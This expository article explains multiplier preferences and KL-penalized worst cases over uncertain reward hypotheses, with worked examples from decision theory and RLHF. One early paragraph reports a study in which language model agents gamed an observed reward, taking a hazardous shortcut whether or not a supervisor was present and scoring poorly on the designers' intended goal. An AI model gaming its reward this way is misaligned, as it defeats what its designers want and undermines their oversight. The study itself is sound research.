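# Multiplier preferences and KL-penalized worst cases over reward hypotheses

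## Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

Multiplier preferences are a rule for choosing among options when the chooser has a best guess at the probabilities but does not fully trust it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the rule in 2001, borrowing from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when their model is somewhat wrong. The chooser imagines an adversary who can move probability towards the cases where an option does badly, but who is penalized for every departure from the best guess. Machine learning researchers have since applied the idea to artificial agents that do not know which reward function expresses what their designers want.

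A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives these numbers, and changes its behaviour to increase their total. A designer can write the function by hand or fit it to human judgements. Either way, it only partly captures what the designer cares about, so an agent that maximizes it may score very well and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

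### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the engineer never thought of, and the reward function gives it an arbitrary value. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the engineer's choice between the two carries no information about lava. A sensible robot would therefore treat the written reward as an observation of what she wants, made in the training environment.

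Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid-world games into text and had language models play them. They recorded both the reward the agent observed and a hidden score for what the game's designers intended. In one game, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous region whether or not a supervisor was present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward in that game and 13.4 on the hidden score, with roughly 40 attainable on both. The prompts did not describe the goal, so some of the low hidden scores across the games may have come from misunderstanding. To check, Çağatan and Zhao told one model in a boat-racing game to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, about half of what was attainable. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, that reward rose but the hidden score did not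 improve.

A learned reward is also uncertain because the data do not fully determine it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences, developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a single response had a median variance between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the kind of prompt, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance is harmless, since one model may simply score everything higher than another. Such offsets cancel in the difference between the scores of a preferred and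 a rejected response. The variance of that difference averaged 2.37 on chat prompts but only 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

Uncertainty about the reward also grows during optimization, when it does the most damage. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they all did about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Optimization pushes a language model towards responses unlike those that people compared, and the reward models tended to disagree more as it went on. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a probability distribution over rewards should replace the single score.

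### Returns under rival rewards

A reward hypothesis, R_i, is a candidate for the true reward function. A policy, π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. The return v_i(π) is the total reward the agent would collect on average by following π if R_i were true. This average accounts for chance events, such as a wheel slipping on wet ground, but not for uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

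The agent's reference prior, p, is its best-guess probability distribution over the hypotheses. The word "prior" is a little misleading, because p often already reflects considerable evidence. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, list several sources for such a distribution, including earlier tasks, human demonstrations, people's preferences between demonstrations, and inverse reward design, which infers the distribution from a hand-written reward.

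Suppose an agent has three reward hypotheses, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C | Mean over the prior | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 8 | −20 | 7.8 | −20 |
| Hedge | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Idle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

One way to interpret the numbers is through the lava story. Bold drives straight across the unfamiliar ground, Hedge takes a longer route around it, Idle barely moves, and C is the hypothesis under which that ground is ruinous.

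The obvious procedure is to compute each policy's average value, Σ p_i v_i(π), and pick the policy with the highest average. Here that is Bold, at 0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.8. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning with this average is the same as planning with a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. The agent's uncertainty has no further effect on its choices unless it can learn more about the reward along the way.

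The complaint is that such an agent accepts rare disasters. Bold carries a one-in-twenty chance of −20, and Javed and colleagues name robotics, finance and healthcare as fields where people want a policy that holds up if the likeliest reward turns out to be wrong. A defender of averaging can fairly answer that if −20 correctly measures how bad the outcome is, the mean already accounts for it. Compared with Hedge, Bold gains 3 under A and 2 under B, which together add 2.5 to its mean, and loses 22 under C, which subtracts 1.1. But this answer depends heavily on C having a probability of 0.05. If that probability were above about 0.107, with A and B keeping their ratio, Hedge would have the higher mean. A factor of two is a small error in a probability inferred from a handful of demonstrations or a model of how designers make mistakes.

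### Measuring a change of belief

To say how large such an error is, one needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of an alternative belief q from the prior p is

KL(q||p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take q = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), which quadruples the probability of C at the expense of A and B. Then

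KL(q||p) = 0.50 log(0.50/0.60) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.35) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.05) = −0.091 − 0.046 + 0.277 = 0.14 nats.

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any weight to a hypothesis that has zero probability under p. The order of the arguments matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the same two beliefs, KL(p||q) is 0.094. If q is certain of C, its divergence from the prior is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

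A shift of 0.14 nats is enough to reorder the policies. Under q, Bold's mean return falls from 7.8 to 3.4, while Hedge's falls only from 6.4 to 5.7.

### Known and unknown odds

Whether an agent should care about such shifts depends on how it ought to treat probabilities it does not trust. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Many decision theorists doubted that this difference affected behaviour, since a person who bets consistently acts as if every event had a definite probability. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a choice in which the difference does affect behaviour.

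Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the colour is red or black.

No single prior fits these choices. Let r be the probability a person gives to red in Urn I, and let u be the utility of money. Betting on red from Urn I has expected utility r u(100) + (1 − r) u(0), and the same bet on Urn II has ½ u(100) + ½ u(0). Preferring Urn II for red requires r < ½. Preferring it for black requires 1 − r < ½, that is, r > ½. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the pattern, because with only two prizes the curvature of u does not affect these comparisons. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derives the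 contradiction from indifference between the colours in Urn I, which forces r = ½ and so implies that all four bets are equally good.

Ellsberg called the missing ingredient ambiguity, a quality of the information behind a probability estimate that determines how much confidence a person puts in it. Ambiguity aversion is the dislike of ambiguity. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but Siniscalchi notes in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that later experiments found similar behaviour. Many people still chose Urn II when Ellsberg lowered its share of red to 49 in 100, so the preference does more than break ties. A small minority preferred the unknown urn, and some people followed expected utility throughout. Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms of expected utility, was among those who violated them and, on reflection, wished to go on doing so.

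Ellsberg himself stated a serious objection. A person's best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, weighted by everything the person knows, so giving them extra weight afterwards counts them twice. His imagined respondent answers that the estimate rests on very little, and that when the stakes are high it is reasonable to ask how much one might lose if it is wrong. Ellsberg thought neither side had a compelling case. The question is harder still for a machine, because people's habits when facing urns are not a reason to build the same habits into an agent. But probabilities over reward hypotheses look much more like Urn I, where the proportions are unknown, than Urn II, because they come from limited data and contestable modelling choices.

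### The worst case over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a person with too little information to form a single prior considers a set of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. If someone thinks the share of red in Urn I could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, they treat a bet on either colour from that urn as having a 0.4 chance of winning, against 0.5 for Urn II. They therefore show the usual preference for Urn II whichever colour they bet on.

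They also proved that a person's choices can be reproduced by the maxmin rule, with some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, exactly when the choices meet certain conditions. These are standard requirements, such as consistent ranking and continuity, plus certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses their order. Uncertainty aversion means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A mixture can be attractive because it can reduce uncertainty about the odds. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide between red and black in Urn I wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler published the theorem in a journal in 1989. It also gave a foundation in individual preferences to minimax, the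 rule of guarding against the largest loss, which the statistician Abraham Wald had called generally reasonable in 1950 for cases where no prior is available.

When the rule is applied to rewards, the policy it chooses depends on the set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution over A, B and C, a policy's lowest expected return equals its lowest return under any single hypothesis, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on that hypothesis. This is the hard worst case, and it favours Idle, whose lowest return is 3, compared with 2 for Hedge and −20 for Bold.

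Idle is a poor choice here because it beats Hedge by only one unit under C, which has probability 0.05, and loses to it by three or four units under the other hypotheses. An agent that averaged over the hypotheses would choose Idle only if C's probability were above about 0.78, whereas a hard worst-case agent would choose it even if that probability were one in a million. Hahami and colleagues similarly criticize taking the minimum over several reward models because it discards everything in the distribution except its lowest point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who used worst-case planning to keep their robot out of the lava, conceded that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

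A smaller set of priors can avoid this. Suppose the probability of C may be anything up to 0.2, while A and B keep their ratio. The lowest expected returns are then 3.4 for Bold, 5.7 for Hedge and 3 for Idle, so the agent picks Hedge. But the choice depends on where the limit is set. With a limit of 0.1 the agent picks Bold, and with a limit of 0.8 it picks Idle. The rule treats all priors within the limit alike, including the best guess of 0.05, and ignores any prior even slightly beyond it.

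Ellsberg had suggested a compromise that does take the best estimate into account. A person weights the expectation under that estimate by their confidence in it, a number between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to the lowest expectation over the distributions that still seem reasonable. If the agent counts every distribution over A, B and C as reasonable, it picks Hedge for any confidence between about 0.23 and 0.94. However, the worst case keeps the same weight no matter how improbable it is. At a confidence of 0.85, the agent would still choose Hedge over Bold if C had a probability of one in a million. Under multiplier preferences, the adversary's penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the best estimate. The divergence for certainty of C is 3.0 nats when C's prior probability is 0.05, and would be 13.8 nats if that probability were one in a million.

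## The penalized worst case and its formula

### From models of the world to models of the reward

Engineers used such a penalty before economists did. In robust control, the designer plays against an adversary who disturbs the system and incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the disturbance. Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981 studied early versions of this game, and Petersen, James and Dupuis studied a version with random shocks in 2000.

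Hansen and Sargent brought the game into economics in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001). Their *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) distinguishes two versions. Multiplier preferences penalize the adversary at a fixed rate for departing from the benchmark model, while constraint preferences forbid departures beyond a fixed size. Multiplier preferences get their name because the penalty rate corresponds to the Lagrange multiplier on the size limit in the constraint version.

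Hansen and Sargent worked out the full theory with Gauhar Turmuhambetova and Noah Williams in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004). The decision maker has one approximating model of the economy, whose state changes by a predictable drift plus random shocks. A second, malevolent player can shift the average shock by h, but incurs a penalty of θh²/2 per unit of time. This penalty is θ times the rate at which the KL divergence between the altered model and the original builds up. The player cannot change the volatility of the shocks, because that would make the divergence infinite. A statistician with a finite record would struggle to tell the altered models that remain from the original. The malevolent player is hypothetical, and Hansen and colleagues describe its malevolence as the decision maker's tool for finding out how fragile a decision rule is.

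All this work concerns doubt about the model of the world. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent describe doubts about both the laws by which one state leads to the next and the distribution of hidden state variables. Later work replaced the models with reward hypotheses. In an appendix, Javed and colleagues applied the formula derived below to a posterior over reward functions, noting that others had already used it with a known reward and an uncertain model of the environment. Hahami and colleagues explicitly made the change from models to rewards for language models, with an adversary that alters the distribution of the reward subject to a KL penalty. They point out that only the reward is in doubt in this setting, since a language model's next state is the text so far plus the token it has just chosen.

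The mathematics applies unchanged to reward hypotheses, because it needs only a list of possibilities with a probability and a payoff for each. One argument for using KL is weaker here than it is for economic models. An economy produces new shocks every quarter, and the divergence between two models indicates how quickly such data would separate them, so a KL penalty is largest for the models that evidence would soon rule out. An agent with reward hypotheses faces a single unknown reward function and never sees repeated draws from p, so it has no comparable record against which to test an alternative belief.

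### The adversary's bargain

The multiplier criterion gives each policy the score

V_θ(π) = min over q of [ Σ q_i v_i(π) + θ KL(q||p) ].

The formula can be read as a game with two moves. The agent picks a policy, and then an adversary who knows that policy picks an alternative belief q to make the total in brackets as small as possible. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls this adversary an "evil alter ego". The agent aims to pick the policy with the highest V_θ. When the adversary moves probability towards hypotheses with low returns, the first term falls but the second rises. The belief penalty θ is the amount that each nat of divergence adds to the total, in the same units as the returns.

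In this example, θ = 10 and Bold's returns are 10, 8 and −20 under hypotheses A, B and C. The table shows four beliefs the adversary might choose, starting with the prior.

| Belief in A, B, C | Expected return | Divergence (nats) | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 7.80 | 0 | 0 | 7.80 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 3.40 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 4.80 |
| 0.30, 0.21, 0.49 | −5.25 | 0.82 | 8.16 | 2.91 |
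| 0, 0, 1 | −20.00 | 3.00 | 29.96 | 9.96 |

Certainty of C produces the lowest return, but its penalty of almost 30 leaves the adversary worse off than doing nothing. The third belief has the lowest total of the four, and the adversary can't do better with any other belief.

### Deriving the tilted belief

To find the best q in general, write the adversary's problem as a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

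L = Σ q_i v_i + θ Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i) + λ(Σ q_i − 1).

Each q_i appears only in its own terms, so the problem separates into one equation per hypothesis. Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives

v_i + θ log(q_i/p_i) + θ + λ = 0,

and solving for q_i gives

q_i = p_i exp(−v_i/θ) exp(−1 − λ/θ).

The last factor is the same for every hypothesis, and its value has to make the probabilities sum to one. Therefore

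q*_i = p_i exp(−v_i/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p_j exp(−v_j/θ).

This is the tilted belief, obtained by multiplying each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the return falls, then rescaling. Every factor is positive, so no probability is negative, and a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero. Because the KL divergence is convex in q, the solution is a minimum. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive it the same way for the unknown parameters of a statistical model. They let utility depend on those parameters, so their version is close to one with reward hypotheses. They also require Z to be finite. It always is for a finite list of hypotheses with finite returns, but it may be infinite for a continuous distribution with a long tail of very low returns.

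The next step is to substitute q* back into the criterion. Taking logarithms of the tilted belief gives log(q*_i/p_i) = −v_i/θ − log Z, and so

v_i + θ log(q*_i/p_i) = −θ log Z

for every hypothesis. The criterion is the average of the left-hand side under q*. Since the right-hand side does not depend on i, the average is simply that constant:

V_θ(π) = −θ log Σ p_i exp(−v_i(π)/θ).

This closed form is the soft minimum, which Hahami and colleagues call the entropic risk measure, its name in finance. It always lies between a policy's lowest return and its mean return under the prior. It cannot exceed the mean because the adversary can always keep the prior, which incurs no penalty. It cannot fall below the lowest return because no belief gives a lower expected return and the penalty is never negative.

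By the same equation, the total in brackets for any belief q equals V_θ(π) + θ KL(q||q*), so choosing any belief other than the tilted belief q* gives the adversary a larger total than the minimum V_θ(π). In the table, the prior's total of 7.80 is 2.91 plus 10 times 0.489, the divergence of the prior from the tilted belief.

### The three policies at a penalty of 10

For Bold, exp(−v_i/θ) is 0.368 under A, 0.449 under B and 7.389 under C. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.221, 0.157 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 0.7474. Dividing by Z gives a tilted belief of 0.295, 0.210 and 0.494. The probability of C is now almost ten times its prior value of 0.05. The closed form gives −10 log 0.7474 = 2.91, the same total as in the table.

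We can check q* by adding θ log(q*_i/p_i) to each hypothesis's return, which should give the same total for every hypothesis. The totals are 10 − 7.09 under A, 8 − 5.09 under B and −20 + 22.91 under C, all equal to 2.91. If one total were lower than the others, the adversary could gain by moving more probability to that hypothesis.

Hedge's returns of 7, 6 and 2 are close together, so the tilted belief raises the probability of C only to 0.077, and the score is 6.33 against a mean of 6.4. Idle returns 3 under every hypothesis, so no change of belief can lower its expected return. The adversary therefore keeps the prior, and the score is 3. Hedge ranks first by a wide margin, and Bold ranks last, just behind Idle.

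Unlike the hard worst case, this ranking depends on how probable C is. If C's prior probability were one in a million, with A and B keeping their ratio, Bold would score 9.22 and Hedge 6.62, and the agent would choose Bold. But a severe enough hypothesis can dominate the score however unlikely it is, because the penalty for making it nearly certain grows only with the logarithm of its improbability. If C, still at one in a million, gave Bold a return of −200, the adversary would incur a penalty of about 13.8 nats, or 138 units of reward, for making C nearly certain. The fall in Bold's expected return would more than outweigh that penalty, and Bold's score would be about −62.

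### A worst-case prior to inspect

The tilted belief changes with the policy. It puts probability 0.49 on C for Bold and 0.05 for Idle, though the agent has the same information in both cases. Neither figure is the agent's opinion. Hansen and Sargent treat worst-case probabilities as a device for making robust choices, not as beliefs that a decision maker holds with confidence. They do think these probabilities deserve serious inspection, and the example shows why.

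Suppose the agent can also toss a weighted coin to choose between Bold and Hedge. At θ = 10 the best such mixture follows Bold about 14 per cent of the time and scores 6.38, slightly more than Hedge alone. The adversary's best reply to the mixture assigns C a probability of 0.106. Bold and Hedge then have the same expected return, 6.12, so an agent that simply maximized expected return under that belief would be indifferent between Bold, Hedge and the mixture.

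More generally, if the available policies include all such mixtures, a minimax theorem usually allows the two players to swap turns without changing the outcome. The adversary then commits to a belief first, and the agent maximizes expected return under it. The robust policy is therefore also the best policy for some prior. If that prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability, no other policy can do at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. A tilted belief meets this condition whenever p does.

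Hansen and Sargent connect this worst-case prior with the statistician I. J. Good, in whose tradition one computes the prior and then judges whether it is reasonable. In the example, the designer would judge whether 0.106 is a sensible probability for C when the best guess is 0.05, which is easier than judging whether θ should be 10. A designer who finds 0.106 absurd has grounds for changing the penalty.

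### Other prices for a change of belief

The KL divergence is one of many ways to charge the adversary. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, studied the whole family. Their variational preferences replace θ KL(q||p) with a general cost c(q):

V(π) = min over q of [ Σ q_i v_i(π) + c(q) ].

The penalty c must be non-negative and convex, equal zero for at least one belief, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It may be infinite for some beliefs. In this theory, the utility function represents a person's attitude to risk, and c represents their attitude to ambiguity. Several familiar rules differ only in c, as the scores for the three policies show.

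| Rule | Cost c(q) | Bold | Hedge | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 if q = p, otherwise infinite | 7.80 | 6.40 | 3 |
| Maxmin over all beliefs | 0 for every q | −20 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiplier, θ = 10 | θ KL(q\|\|p) | 2.91 | 6.33 | 3 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 10 | (θ/2)(Σ q_i²/p_i − 1) | 5.72 | 6.34 | 3 |

For maxmin over a smaller set of priors, the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. This jump at the edge of the set is why the agent's choice was so sensitive to the limit on C's probability. The KL penalty instead rises smoothly from zero at the best guess.

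*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* combines the two shapes by giving the decision maker a set of structured models instead of a single reference. The adversary incurs no penalty for beliefs within the set, and the penalty for other beliefs grows with their distance from it. For rewards, this would suit a designer who has two or three defensible priors over the hypotheses and no good reason to choose between them.

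The mean-variance rule scores a policy by its mean return minus its variance divided by 2θ. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, show that the cost behind it is a multiple of the relative Gini concentration index, Σ q_i²/p_i − 1. Minimizing with this cost gives the adversary the belief

q_i = p_i (1 + (m − v_i)/θ),

where m is the policy's mean return over the prior. The adjustment is linear in the return, whereas the KL cost makes it exponential. Near the prior the two costs almost coincide, so Hedge has nearly the same score under both. For large shifts the Gini cost grows much faster. Certainty of C would cost the adversary 95 units instead of 30, and against Bold the adversary raises C only to 0.19.

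If a policy's return under some hypothesis exceeds its mean by more than θ, the linear formula gives that hypothesis an invalid negative probability. The mean-variance score is therefore a variational preference only for policies whose returns never exceed their mean by more than θ. All three policies meet this condition at θ = 10, since Bold's best return is only 2.2 above its mean. The condition limits only returns above the mean, so Bold's very low return under C does not violate it.

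Where the condition fails, the rule can rank lower payoffs above higher ones. The portfolio paper compares two prospects over four equally likely states, one paying 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other 1, 2, 3 and 5. With θ = 0.5, the mean-variance score is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the second, although the second never pays less. The extra unit raises the variance by more than it raises the mean. One repair keeps the Gini cost but minimizes only over genuine probabilities. Both prospects then score 1.625, because the adversary puts no weight on the two best states and the extra unit has no effect. With the KL cost, the adversary leaves some weight on every state with positive prior probability, so the second prospect scores strictly higher at the same θ, though only by about 0.001.

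This flaw affects uncertainty-weighted optimization, a rule that Hahami and colleagues discuss, which takes the mean score from several reward models and subtracts a multiple of the variance. A response's combined score can fall because one model rates it more highly.

The variational family differs from maxmin in requiring only a weaker form of certainty-independence. Multiplier preferences violate the original condition because mixing two options with the same sure outcome can reverse their order. At θ = 10, the agent prefers Idle, which scores 3, to Bold, which scores 2.91. Mixing each half and half with a sure return of zero halves all the returns, so Idle scores 1.5. Bold's returns become 5, 4 and −10, and it scores 3.09, so the agent now prefers Bold. The order reverses because the stakes are smaller but the penalty per nat is unchanged, which leads the adversary to choose a smaller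 change of belief.

The weaker condition keeps the mixing proportions fixed and varies only the sure outcome. For example, replacing the sure zero with a sure 4 adds 2 to both scores, so their order cannot change. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on whether an agent should be more cautious when it has more to lose, as a multiplier agent is, or equally cautious at every scale, as a maxmin agent is.

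These conditions leave the cost function almost entirely open. Hansen and Sargent observe that the axioms for variational preferences do not specify how to penalize a change of prior, just as axioms for choice under risk do not specify the shape of a utility function. Strzalecki justified KL in particular by adding an axiom from Savage.

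## Equivalence to exponential risk aversion

The soft minimum has an ordinary expected utility inside it. Because −θ log(z) falls as z rises, ranking policies by V_θ gives the same order as ranking them by

Σ p_i φ_θ(v_i(π)), where φ_θ(v) = −exp(−v/θ).

An agent that used this formula would trust its prior completely, with no adversary involved. Its caution would come from the shape of φ_θ, which rises steeply at low returns and flattens at high ones. Economists model risk aversion with curves of this kind. At θ = 10, the expected value of φ_θ is −0.531 for Hedge, −0.741 for Idle and −0.747 for Bold, which gives the same ranking as with the adversary. V_θ is the policy's certainty equivalent, the sure return that the risk-averse agent would value as much as the policy.

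Economists say this curve has constant absolute risk aversion. Their usual measure of risk aversion, −φ″/φ′, equals 1/θ at every level of return, so the agent's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on its starting wealth. Suppose a policy returns 0 under one of two equally likely hypotheses and 10 under the other. At θ = 10, its certainty equivalent is 3.80, which is 1.20 below the mean. If both returns rise by 100, the certainty equivalent is 103.80, again 1.20 below the mean.

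Control theorists found the equivalence first. Jacobson and Whittle connected their early versions of the adversary's game with risk-sensitive control, in which a controller minimizes the expected exponential of a cost. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, set out the connection for problems with a quadratic objective, linear dynamics and normally distributed shocks. Their risk-sensitive decision maker has no doubts about the model. At each step, however, this decision maker replaces the expected value of the future, U, with

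(2/σ) log E[exp(σU/2)],

where σ is negative. Their robust decision maker uses plain expectations but plays against the shock-shifting adversary of robust control, whose penalty here is θ times the square of the shift. When θ = −1/σ, the two follow exactly the same decision rule. (The KL divergence of such a shift is half its square, so the penalty is 2θ per nat, which accounts for the twos in the formula.) The two problems have different optimal values, but the difference is a constant that no decision affects.

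The size of the shocks changes the best rule for a risk-sensitive or robust decision maker. In the ordinary quadratic problem, the best rule is the same whether the shocks are large, small or absent.

### The sure-thing principle

These results take the formula as given, whereas Strzalecki's theorem identifies which patterns of choice the formula describes. Each option in the theorem assigns a lottery with known odds to each hypothesis. The axioms are those of variational preferences plus Savage's sure-thing principle. The variational axioms are consistent ranking, continuity, monotonicity (an option at least as good under every hypothesis is at least as good overall), uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence. If at least three hypotheses matter to the agent, its choices satisfy all the axioms exactly when the multiplier criterion reproduces them for some utility function, prior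 and θ.

Under the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same return under hypothesis A, their ranking must depend only on their returns under B and C, so changing the shared return must never reverse it. The usual argument is that if A is true, the choice makes no difference, and if A is false, the return under A is irrelevant.

An option called Uneven returns 8 under B and 0 under C, and one called Even returns 6 under both. Each returns x under A, and the prior is still 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The table gives Uneven's score and then Even's for three values of x.

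| Rule | x = −6 | x = 0 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, probability of C at most 0.2 | −0.84, −1.58 | 2.36, 2.21 | 7.41, 8.02 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 10 | −2.97, −2.93 | 2.07, 1.97 | 8.55, 8.21 |
| Multiplier, θ = 10 | −2.63, −2.72 | 2.14, 1.99 | 8.49, 8.20 |

The maxmin agent prefers Uneven when x is 0 and Even when x is 10. When the return under A is high, the adversary's best response to either option is to raise C's probability to its limit, which hurts Uneven more. The mean-variance agent also switches, at about x = −4.3. The multiplier agent prefers Uneven for every x, because the shared return adds the same term, 0.60 exp(−x/θ), to both sums.

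The theorem needs three hypotheses because, with only two, the principle adds nothing to monotonicity. If two options agree under one hypothesis, they can differ only under the other, so monotonicity already determines their order.

### Why a common shift forces the exponential

Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks options by a sum with one term per hypothesis, Σ p_i φ(v_i), for some increasing function φ. Economists call this second-order expected utility. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave, but at this stage φ could still be any increasing concave function, such as a square root.

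Weak certainty independence removes that freedom by requiring the order of two mixtures to stay the same when the sure outcome they share changes. Such a change shifts all their returns equally, so a common shift in returns cannot affect the agent's choices.

A square root fails this test. An agent with φ(v) = √v values the earlier policy, which returns 0 or 10 under two equally likely hypotheses, at 2.50, so it prefers a sure return of 4. If every return rises by 100, the agent values the policy at 104.94 and prefers it to a sure 104. An exponential agent with θ = 10 values the policy at 3.80 before the increase and 103.80 after it, so it chooses the sure return both times.

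To see that only the exponential passes, fix a shift k. The functions φ(v) and φ(v + k) must rank all options in the same order. Two functions whose expected values always give the same order can differ only in scale and zero point, so

φ(v + k) = a(k) φ(v) + b(k)

for some numbers a(k) and b(k). If φ is differentiable, its slope satisfies

φ′(v + k) = a(k) φ′(v).

Shifting v by k therefore multiplies the slope of φ by a factor that does not depend on v. Only an exponential or constant slope has this property. Since φ is increasing and concave, its slope is positive and never rises, so it must be either constant or proportional to exp(−v/θ) for some positive θ. If the slope is constant, the agent maximizes expected return. If it is exponential, integrating it gives −exp(−v/θ), up to scale and zero point. Strzalecki reaches the same conclusion without assuming that φ is differentiable, using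 known solutions of this functional equation. The closed form of the criterion then shows that the exponential case is equivalent to a worst case with a KL penalty.

Apart from plain expected utility, only multiplier preferences belong to both families. If the adversary faces some other cost, such as the Gini cost behind the mean-variance rule, the resulting score is not a second-order expected utility for any φ, and if φ has some other curved shape, the sum is not a penalized worst case under any cost function. This gives a designer a reason to choose KL that does not depend on its convenience or on statistical detection. The reason holds only if the designer accepts both conditions behind it, and a designer who thinks an agent should become bolder as all its returns rise has grounds to reject one of them.

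The theorem also shows that an agent's choices determine the prior p uniquely, the utility function up to its scale and zero point, and θ once that scale is fixed. If the utility function is doubled, θ must also double to represent the same choices.

### Whether robustness is risk aversion renamed

If fear of a wrong prior and risk aversion lead to the same choices, "robustness" may be only a new name for risk aversion. This objection is correct when all the uncertainty is of one kind. Strzalecki gives the example of two people. One has utility equal to the amount of money, z, and a belief penalty of θ = 1. The other has utility −exp(−z) and trusts the prior completely. If every bet they face has unknown odds, they make identical choices. Their choices depend only on the combined function φ_θ(u(z)), so an observer cannot tell how much of its curvature comes from u and how much from θ.

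The relabelling also works in reverse. An observer can describe any expected-utility maximizer whose utility is bounded above as a multiplier agent with any value of θ, by adjusting the utility function to compensate. In such a setting, an estimate of θ from behaviour alone is therefore meaningless.

Doubt about a model can also have the same effect on saving as greater patience. Hansen and Sargent study how much a consumer with uncertain income saves. With a discount factor of 0.9971 per period, the consumer saves more with a small concern for robustness than with full trust in the income model. A consumer with full trust and a discount factor of 0.9995 would follow exactly the same saving plan as the one concerned about robustness. The two would price risky claims to future consumption differently, so data on asset prices, unlike data on saving, can distinguish them.

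For reward uncertainty, what separates the two attitudes is a second kind of uncertainty with known odds. The multiplier criterion averages over known odds linearly and applies φ_θ only to the uncertainty about hypotheses. Return to Ellsberg's urns, and let a win be worth 10 units of utility and a loss 0. A bet on Urn II, with its 50 red and 50 black balls, is worth ½ × 10 = 5. For Urn I the agent's best guess is also one half for each colour, but an adversary can move it. At θ = 10 the bet is worth

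−10 log(½ exp(−1) + ½) = 3.80

whichever colour the agent picks. The adversary lowers the probability of the chosen colour to 0.27, so the worst-case belief about red is 0.27 when the agent bets on red and 0.73 when it bets on black. The agent strictly prefers Urn II for both colours, which is Ellsberg's pattern. An agent that was merely risk-averse would apply φ_θ to every outcome, whatever the source of the uncertainty, and would value both urns at 3.80.

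This result depends on which uncertainty the modeller treats as known odds. Ellsberg also described a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the hypotheses are the three colours, the multiplier criterion cannot reproduce these choices, because the second pair of bets only adds a win on yellow to both bets in the first, and the sure-thing principle then requires the same order. The criterion can reproduce them if the hypotheses are the possible contents of the urn and the draw from given contents counts as known odds. For example, suppose the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability. At θ = 10, red is worth 3.33 and black 2.79, while "black or yellow" is worth 6.67 and "red or yellow" 6.12.

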